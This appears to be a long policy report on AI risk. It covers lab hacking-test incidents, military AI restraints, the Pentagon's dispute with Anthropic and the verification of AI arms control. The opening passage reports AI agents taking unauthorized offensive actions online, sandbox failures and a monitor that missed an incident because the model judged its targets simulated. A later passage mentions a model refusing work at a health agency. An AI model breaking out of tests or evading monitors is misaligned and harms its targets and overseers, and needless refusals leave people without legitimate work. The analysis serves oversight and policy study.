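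Organizations outside the commercial race also made mistakes. METR (2026), which doesn't sell models, disclosed that it had accidentally left part of its computer system exposed, and that attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through it in May. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had failed to control the model rather than to isolate it. METR's initial scan of its own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone, but a first scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did.

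Poor contracting explains the open connection at Anthropic better than competition does. All four incidents involved one contractor, Irregular, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about a basic condition of the test. Irregular responded that the risks call for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A written checklist that both companies had to sign might have prevented the misunderstanding.

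What happened at OpenAI was partly due to novelty. The company calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization, and its staff had no clear rule for when strange behavior in a test became an emergency. But novelty doesn't explain why OpenAI left its monitor off, since both companies already watched their models closely in other work. They seem to have underestimated the risk of tests because the targets were fictional.

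Even so, competition probably made these errors more likely. An investigator could measure its effect by comparing how often staff made setup errors just before a launch and in quieter weeks. The companies' internal logs should contain both the errors and the dates.

### What the pauses and new rules changed

In April, before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This effort fixed many faults but missed the tests that contractors ran. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

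After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training. Its new rules require contractors to check that the sandbox is closed before every test, and to watch each run live so they can stop it if the model exceeds its limits. Contractors should also confirm that each task has a solution.

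OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible for the attack on 25 July. It also paused a type of training for its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says the work caused significant costs and delays. Its most useful new rule is that staff responding to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. There was no such rule on 27 June, when the staff on call let a test continue, and someone would have had to make the case for stopping it.

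Evidence that these measures work comes mostly from the companies' own tests on past incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its break-ins. Another monitor, which reads records afterwards, missed one of the three main incidents because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. These tests are also fairly easy, since the companies designed the new measures after studying the same incidents.

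METR agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to act on Amodei's promise to give independent evaluators access, starting with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members and may publish findings about incidents as well as general risks. METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of development is separate from the break-in investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

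Even with full access, METR would need a great many test runs to tell whether break-ins had become rarer. At the old rate of one in 23,500 runs, Anthropic would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 70,000 runs without a break-in, so a few thousand clean runs would prove very little. Even 70,000 might be too few, because four of the six original break-ins came from a single test and so were not independent. Inspectors can learn more quickly by trying to get out of the sandboxes themselves.

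## Do states keep restraints on military AI?

States have accepted very few restraints specific to military AI, and most of those are political statements that carry no penalty. Critics who accuse an armed force of violating norms on military AI are therefore often invoking a rule its government never accepted. The general laws of war do bind every armed force, and they require it to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These duties apply whether a person or a program chooses the target.

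### What states have accepted

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Whoever activates it may not know exactly what it will hit or when. A drone that a pilot steers to its target by remote control is not autonomous.

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review certain weapons before anyone develops or fields them, but the Pentagon can waive the review or rewrite the directive.

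In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states pledge to use AI within international law, test their systems, and train staff not to trust them too readily. China and Russia have not endorsed it. An early version asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause before other states signed up.

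A series of summits on responsible military AI has produced similar statements. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the statement, and the United States and China declined. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Restraint | Who has accepted it | Legal force | What would clearly break it |
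|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | All states | Binding | Attacking civilians deliberately or indiscriminately |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The United States | Binding within the Pentagon, which can revise it | Fielding a covered weapon with neither a review nor a waiver |
| Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states | None | Little, because its terms are broad |
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | The United States and China | None | Letting an AI system decide on a launch |
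| Trump-Xi understanding (2026) | The United States and China, by an American account | None, and unwritten | Unclear |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Undecided | Nothing yet |

### The talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying the Guardian's reporting, adds that Russia deliberately drew out the negotiations.

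The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how members apply existing rules. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. They could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s, but it would bind only the states that joined.

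The United States and China have been negotiating bilaterally. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two would open a dialogue by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims include keeping human judgment in control and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

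After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has published a definition of "major", so each could later interpret the word in its own way, as the Americans and Soviets did with "debris" in the 1963 test ban.

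### How people lose control of the decision

A government can deliberately give up human judgment over the use of force, for example by fielding a weapon that picks its own targets. It can also require a person to approve every strike but leave that person too little time to judge.

Suppose ten officers each spend 12 hours a day reviewing proposed targets. With 50 targets a day, they can spend 144 minutes on each. The army then installs software that proposes 1,000 a day, which leaves about seven minutes per target. At 10,000 a day, it leaves 43 seconds. An officer still approves every strike, and the rule is still in force. But a commander who increases the flow of targets without adding reviewers has good reason to know that the officers will start to skim, so any resulting breach would be reckless.

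The best-known allegations of this kind concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and mainly checked whether the target was a man.

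The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would catch few of these errors, because civilian men would also pass the check.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. This is partly compatible with the officers' account, since an army can require independent checks and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on each. But the officers also said that the army approved heavy reliance on Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names. If that is true, commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, so the pace of operations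 alone can't explain what happened.

These figures are hard to verify because the officers are anonymous and outsiders haven't been able to examine the army's records. The 10 percent comes from the army's own sample and its own definition of a militant, which the officers said had shifted over time. It can't be used to work out how many people died because of mistakes on the list, since the army did not attack everyone on it. A short review also doesn't prove that a particular strike was unlawful, because that depends on who the target was, what the officers knew and how many civilians they expected to harm.

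In Ukraine, the pressure comes from electronic jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Developers responded with software that guides the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian appears. This loss of control is part of the design, and no rule that Ukraine or Russia has accepted specifically forbids it. Ukraine was nevertheless among the states that supported or were open to new rules in Geneva, according to LB.ua.

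The United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military said humans make the final decisions. A person can make a final decision after hours of analysis or a few seconds, so this assurance is of little use without review times and error rates. A News similarly notes that public information about autonomous weapons often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

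Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before their adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. Competition can weaken human control even if neither side wants to lose it, because a commander who takes longer to check a target may lose the chance to strike first.

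### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply military AI set some of the restraints on its use, and a government can press them to remove those restraints. Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model, so it might never have learned of a violation.

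In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop them as well, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* says has traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

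Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

Speaking for Anthropic, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also believed that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could reveal about Americans. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

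The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the prohibited uses. Its spokesperson, quoted by Fox News, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that "operate without human involvement". The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A Pentagon official said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to request exceptions.

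If the Pentagon didn't want these uses, Anthropic's restrictions would have made little practical difference to it. But the phrase "all lawful uses" protects a supplier less than it may seem to, because neither a dedicated treaty nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons outright. The phrase would therefore allow their use within the general laws of war. Even if the Pentagon's current leaders have no interest in these uses, their successors might, and a restriction in the contract would bind them for as long as the contract lasted.

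The Pentagon has a stronger argument about reliability. A model trained to avoid certain tasks might refuse an order during an operation, when lives depend on it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that the California court gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the government's evidence for the danger was thin. The refusals it cited came from a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, which can reduce the risk of a refusal in battle, though tests can't reproduce every situation a model will face.

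### Where the courts stand

Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to sabotage by an "adversary". The judge noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She pointed out that, the day after the formal designation, an official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

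On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. It also found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a refusal in battle. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

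The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while a permanent injunction blocks the wider ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. News reports up to early December mention no decision.

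No public evidence shows that the Pentagon used Claude in a way the contract prohibited. The Pentagon openly pressed Anthropic to remove the restraint, so this is a case of a customer trying to revise a rule. Other suppliers made the pressure more effective. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A supplier that insists on a restraint may therefore lose the contract without preventing the use it objects to. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the appeals ruling may let the government treat other American companies' restrictions as security risks, which gives those companies another reason not to impose any.

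### Can reciprocity restrain a weapon whose autonomy is hidden?

Armed forces have sometimes held back a weapon because they expected the enemy to retaliate with it, as Britain and Germany did with poison gas. Either country would have noticed a gas attack at once, whether it was a first use or a reprisal.

Autonomy is much harder to see. The same drone can follow a pilot's commands or choose its own targets, and engineers can switch it from one to the other by installing new software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining what an AI system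 will do.

An invented example shows how this weakens reciprocity. Two states agree that a person must approve every strike. One of them makes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them autonomous and therefore violations. The other side's analysts identify 70 percent of the autonomous strikes but also mistake 20 percent of the approved ones for autonomous, so they report 225 violations, of which only 35 are real. If the violator then makes 200 of its 1,000 strikes autonomously, four times as many as before, the reports rise only to 300. A state that retaliated for every report would mostly be punishing compliance, and it might mistake the increase for noise. The analysts could correct their totals if they knew their error rates, but measuring those rates would require confirmed cases, which the rival has no reason to supply.

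Retaliation has the same weakness. If the second state responds by no longer requiring human approval for its own strikes, the first may not notice, in which case the retaliation would not deter it. The second state could announce the change, but it would then be admitting to a breach while its rival denied one.

States also have more to gain from autonomy than they had from gas. By Bondar's figures, a Ukrainian unit hits several times as many targets with autonomous navigation as without it. If the unit gave it up, it couldn't be sure that the Russians had done the same. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by examining the software on captured drones, but a side that finds target recognition on a drone still may not know whether a person chose the drone's last target.

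Reciprocal restraint is more promising for nuclear weapons, although outsiders can't see inside a nuclear command system either. A false alarm in an automated launch system could destroy both countries, so each has its own strong reason to keep people in charge. This resembles the assurance game, in which a little trust is enough for both sides to cooperate. The main threat to this restraint is a country's fear that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond, which would make an automatic response more attractive.

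For other weapons, governments could agree on conduct they can observe. For example, two navies might agree to keep armed drones a fixed distance from each other's ships. Radar can track a drone that comes too close, and the other navy can respond in a way that both sides see. Such a rule would let each navy automate its drones as much as it liked but reduce the chance that a drone's mistake starts a fight.

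## How far do the precedents carry over to AI?

Governments have limited nuclear weapons, warships and poison gas with some success, so a treaty on AI isn't obviously hopeless. How useful these precedents are depends on what an AI treaty would forbid and whether other countries could detect violations.

### When states keep arms agreements

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts at arms control ranging from ancient bans on poisoned weapons to modern treaties, and counted an attempt as a success only if it restrained what states did. They conclude that for an attempt to succeed, states must want the restraint and be able to make it work.

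States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon gives them the same power. Gas is useful too, since it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, but most states consider it too cruel and too likely to provoke retaliation. The ban on permanently blinding lasers was easier to accept because armies could still use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

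To make a restraint work, states need a clear rule they can follow and a way to see whether others follow it. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree. A treaty's legal force seems to have made little or no difference.

These criteria are more useful as a checklist than for predicting results. Nobody has an independent measure of how useful or horrible a weapon is, so a historian can explain almost any failed ban afterwards by saying the weapon was too valuable.

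The table applies the checklist to two possible rules. One caps the compute a developer may use to train a single model. The other bans small drones that choose which people to attack.

| Criterion | Cap on training compute | Ban on small drones that choose human targets |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the rule forbids | Possibly very high, in the economy as well as in war | High, especially where jamming cuts drones off from their pilots |
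| Perceived horror | Low, unless a large model causes a disaster | High |
| Clarity | A single number, but developers could dispute what counts as one model | Simple to state, but a pilot's share in the choice can vary |
| Ability to comply | Good, since developers plan their training runs | Poor for a unit whose radio links keep failing |
| Ability to verify | Possible if inspectors can find and check the chips | Very poor, since the software is invisible from outside |
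| Countries needed | Few, as long as few can obtain enough advanced chips | Many, because small drones are cheap |

The cap looks more workable than the drone ban, but governments have less reason to want it. The world understood the horror of gas and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them, and the same may be true of very large AI models.

The cap would also have to count all the compute that went into a model's predecessors. Otherwise, a developer could train a model up to the limit, declare it finished, and then start a "new" model from the old one.

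Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones, whatever software they run, because a drone's owner could change its software as soon as inspectors left. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads, because outsiders could see a missile more easily than what it carried. But a broader ban is harder to accept, since an army that would give up drones that pick their own targets may refuse to give up piloted ones as well.

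### Proving compliance without inviting attack

A state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors look everywhere, but the inspectors might also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. In each round, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring detects a failed attempt with probability τ. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with what it gets if the agreement collapses. S is what the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating if

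S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, either because its new weapons become obvious or because monitoring detects the attempt. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating.

Suppose S is 4, G is 20 and k is 0.2. Monitoring must then detect at least 39 percent of failed attempts if secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success in each round, and at least 94 percent if the chance is 20 percent. Suppose also that any inspections able to detect more than 60 percent would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two states can then reach an agreement in the slower, 10 percent case but not in the faster, 20 percent case.

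If inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, some level of monitoring would always be enough that the states wouldn't have to trust each other, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain which weapons governments limited between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so navies could count each other's ships without inspectors, and governments agreed to limit them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had.

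Iraq is a more troubling case. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to look there. But the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, they learned that Iraq had none and had suspended its programs by 1996.

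The Iraq case is good evidence that a state may refuse inspections even when it has no violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off, which is too confident, since by their own account the United States was already trying to remove Saddam.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

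Inspectors in a data center might see a company's methods, its customers' data or military work. They would also learn where to strike in a war. An AI equivalent of the missile sensor would report only how much compute a training run had used.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

Most technologies with military uses also have civilian ones. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that if the two uses look alike, arms control inspectors must look more closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also part of many other systems, they argue, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

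Ships have many uses, but a warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, so navies can monitor one another from a distance. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States have let them in partly because inspectors learn little about a country's armed forces from visiting a nuclear power plant.

The same AI model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and both may use it throughout their operations. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and they place space systems there too. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle.

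Vaynman and Volpe expect an AI version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, to fail. They think its inspectors would probably need to see a state's algorithms, its training data and how it uses its models, and that no state would accept this.

Their argument is stronger against the drone ban than against the compute cap. A cap on all large training runs applies to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors needn't tell them apart. But the cap also limits models for medicine and business. If governments demanded an exemption for military data centers, inspectors would have to work out which training runs were really military.

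Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, for example by requiring military systems to use separate hardware or carry a watermark. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. But a state that wanted to disguise a military system would leave the watermark off. Other states would have to inspect unmarked systems before they could trust that they were civilian, and the cartel is meant to avoid the need for such inspections.

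### How well has nuclear verification worked?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Baker, who did the study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, examined three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest monitoring system in wide use had no known major failure.

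Earlier systems did worse. Under the inspection agreements the IAEA began using in the early 1970s, inspectors checked the nuclear sites a state declared. No state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret sites, which the inspections missed.

After discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit suspicious places a state has not declared. Baker calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while following it. Inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear activity there, though Iran denies seeking a bomb.

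A clean record against so few violators is weak evidence. A system that catches half of all violators has a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The record also omits any violations that nobody discovered. Baker replies that states with nuclear weapons usually want others to know, because a secret weapon deters nobody. That is a good reason to doubt that many finished bombs remain hidden, but a weaker reason to doubt that unfinished programs do.

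How good the record looks also depends on what counts as success. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring of the INF Treaty adequate because the United States did detect Russia's banned missile, but detection took five years or more, which would be far too long under an AI agreement.

Among these precedents, the nuclear test-ban monitoring system has had the clearest success. Its network of about 300 stations, which monitor for explosions and sample the air, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. However, training an AI model causes no explosion that a distant sensor could detect.

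### Could inspectors keep track of AI chips?

Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only for models that require very large numbers of specialized chips. Inspectors would check that chips in data centers had built-in mechanisms for recording their work, such as a log that reveals any tampering, and then use those records to check compliance.

This requires engineers to develop secure, affordable ways to check the chips without exposing private data. It also requires governments to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can expand later.

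Checking declared chips is the easier task. The IAEA checks random samples of nuclear material and aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. Suppose a country declares a million AI chips, but 10,000 are missing or have altered logs. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If only 1,000 chips are missing or have altered logs, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

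But a random sample can't include a chip that the country never declared. Smuggled chips could therefore become the AI equivalent of Iraq's secret nuclear sites.

Existing export controls show how hard it is to follow chips across borders. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would go. It also cites a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

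Cloud access is a separate problem. A violator can rent a chip from abroad even if it is in a declared data center in a country that follows the rules. Inspectors would need to know who was using the chip and how much work it was doing, as well as where it was.

These examples show that people try to get around chip controls, but Dodge and Hochberg don't say how many chips were involved, and the quantity matters. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 50,000 chips for three months. A violator with 5,000 hidden chips would need 30 months to do the same work, even if it divided the work perfectly among them. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing the run in that time.

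Better algorithms could help the violator. Suppose that each year they halve the compute needed for a given result. A violator that would need 30 months if it started immediately would then need 15 if it waited a year before starting, and seven and a half if it waited two. A quantity of smuggled chips that looks harmless when countries sign an agreement could therefore become dangerous without any further smuggling.

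The Chinese company DeepSeek shows why this concern is realistic. In January 2025 it released a model that could compete with leading American systems on many tasks and had reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Dodge and Hochberg say the model "almost certainly" learned from the outputs of Western models, which would be another way to save compute. A cap on training compute wouldn't stop a developer from copying a stronger model's answers, though it could limit how strong that model was.

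Engineers have not clearly met Baker's first condition. Baker relied on Yonadav Shavit's research, which was still under way in 2023, and said privacy-preserving checks "may be technically feasible". Two years later, Vaynman and Volpe still expected effective checks to expose algorithms and training data. If chips could reliably report only the amount of compute used, much of that objection would disappear. Nobody can know whether such a mechanism works until someone tests it against a government that is trying to defeat it.

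There has been more progress on Baker's second condition within countries than between them. The European Commission can demand access to advanced models, and METR has worked inside Anthropic. These arrangements could give inspectors experience and get companies used to visits, much as the IAEA began with research reactors before it covered whole countries. But neither lets the United States and China inspect each other. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as a challenge to the British and American AI safety institutes. If the two countries develop separate institutions, a shared inspection system may be harder to build.

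### The case against an AI treaty

Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that published Koch and colleagues' study of treaty violations, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They also think China is behind in AI models and hardware and would use an agreement to slow the United States while catching up.

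They add that inspectors can't apply the methods of arms control to AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They instead propose that the United States move as fast as possible and deny chips, chipmaking tools, software and expertise to China and other adversaries.

The AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains the verification argument and the chip examples, according to a note by the two people who edited that part. The argument may still be right, but its factual claims are worth checking against other sources.

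In Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring deters a state that would cheat if it could, so an AI agreement could hold even if China intends to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg call the Soviet and Russian record on arms treaties "extremely poor", but Baker notes that Moscow is widely thought to have mostly kept to the limits on its long-range nuclear weapons. The disagreement is about whether monitoring of AI could be good enough.

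China's position as the follower matters less if China complies. A freeze on both countries would preserve the American lead. A cap set above the current level of the American models would let China catch up to the cap, but no further. China could overtake the United States only by cheating or by finding better algorithms within the limit.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument that one model can have many uses is persuasive against rules on how people use a model, but weaker against a cap on training, which applies before anyone uses the model. They say that inspectors can't check or limit computing time, but they don't discuss chips that record the computations they run.

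Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on smuggling also counts against their own policy, because denying China chips will be difficult if smugglers can defeat export controls. The controls have to work without China's cooperation, whereas a treaty could at least give inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centers. Dodge and Hochberg answer that governments could enforce the controls much better, and they cite estimates that America and its allies can keep their advantage in key supplies for five to ten years. But advocates of a treaty can likewise answer that inspections could be much better enforced. Chips already smuggled into China would also weaken a future treaty, because China could leave them out of its declaration.

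Scharre and Lamberth take a middle position. They consider a ban on all military AI impractical but think states may agree to limit particular uses. They also recommend using export controls to keep chip production concentrated in a few countries, which would make a later agreement easier to enforce. However, they warn that the controls may have the opposite effect if a country responds by building its own chip industry.

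### Problems the precedents did not have

Nuclear inspectors have long visited privately owned power plants, so private ownership alone doesn't make inspection impossible. During the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by offering to let inspectors into their commercial plants. But private companies build the most advanced AI models, and they compete with companies in their own country as well as abroad. A government that signs an AI treaty would have to control developers that may know far more about the technology than its officials. If a developer secretly exceeded the treaty's cap, other countries might blame the government for a breach it knew nothing about.

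A breach is also much harder to undo in AI. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile or remove uranium from a building, and neither can be copied. A trained model is a set of files, so a country that admitted exceeding the compute cap and promised to delete the model could show inspectors an empty disk and keep a copy elsewhere. An AI agreement therefore depends more on stopping a forbidden training run before it ends.

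Rules for AI also go out of date faster. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread poison gas but not canisters, and Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. A cap on training compute could leave a similar gap if developers learned to make models more capable by using more compute after training. The cap would also weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years an unchanged cap would allow models that would have needed 32 times the limit when countries signed.

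The IAEA took about 25 years to add the Additional Protocol to its earlier inspection agreements, and each state still had to accept it separately. An AI agreement could let a technical body lower the cap without a new treaty. But governments would then have to accept limits they had not yet seen, on a technology that many consider vital to their security.

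## How should rivals respond when they cannot tell cheating from a mistake?

Inspectors of AI projects would often find apparent cheating that may have an innocent cause, such as a rack of chips with a missing log. Punishing every such event would mostly punish honest parties, but excusing them all would invite cheating. Rivals should usually investigate and ask for a repair before they punish, because what happens after the repair can be better evidence of intent than the event itself. This advice is hardest to follow when a secret advance could succeed within months.

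### How much does a suspicious event prove?

Suppose 1,000 parties have agreed to a rule and 5 percent of them, or 50, secretly cheat. In a given year, 80 percent of the cheats (40) and 20 percent of the honest parties (190) have a suspicious event. A party that has a suspicious event therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being a cheat, or about 17 percent. The chance is this low because there are 19 times as many honest parties as cheats, while a cheat is only four times as likely to have a suspicious event.

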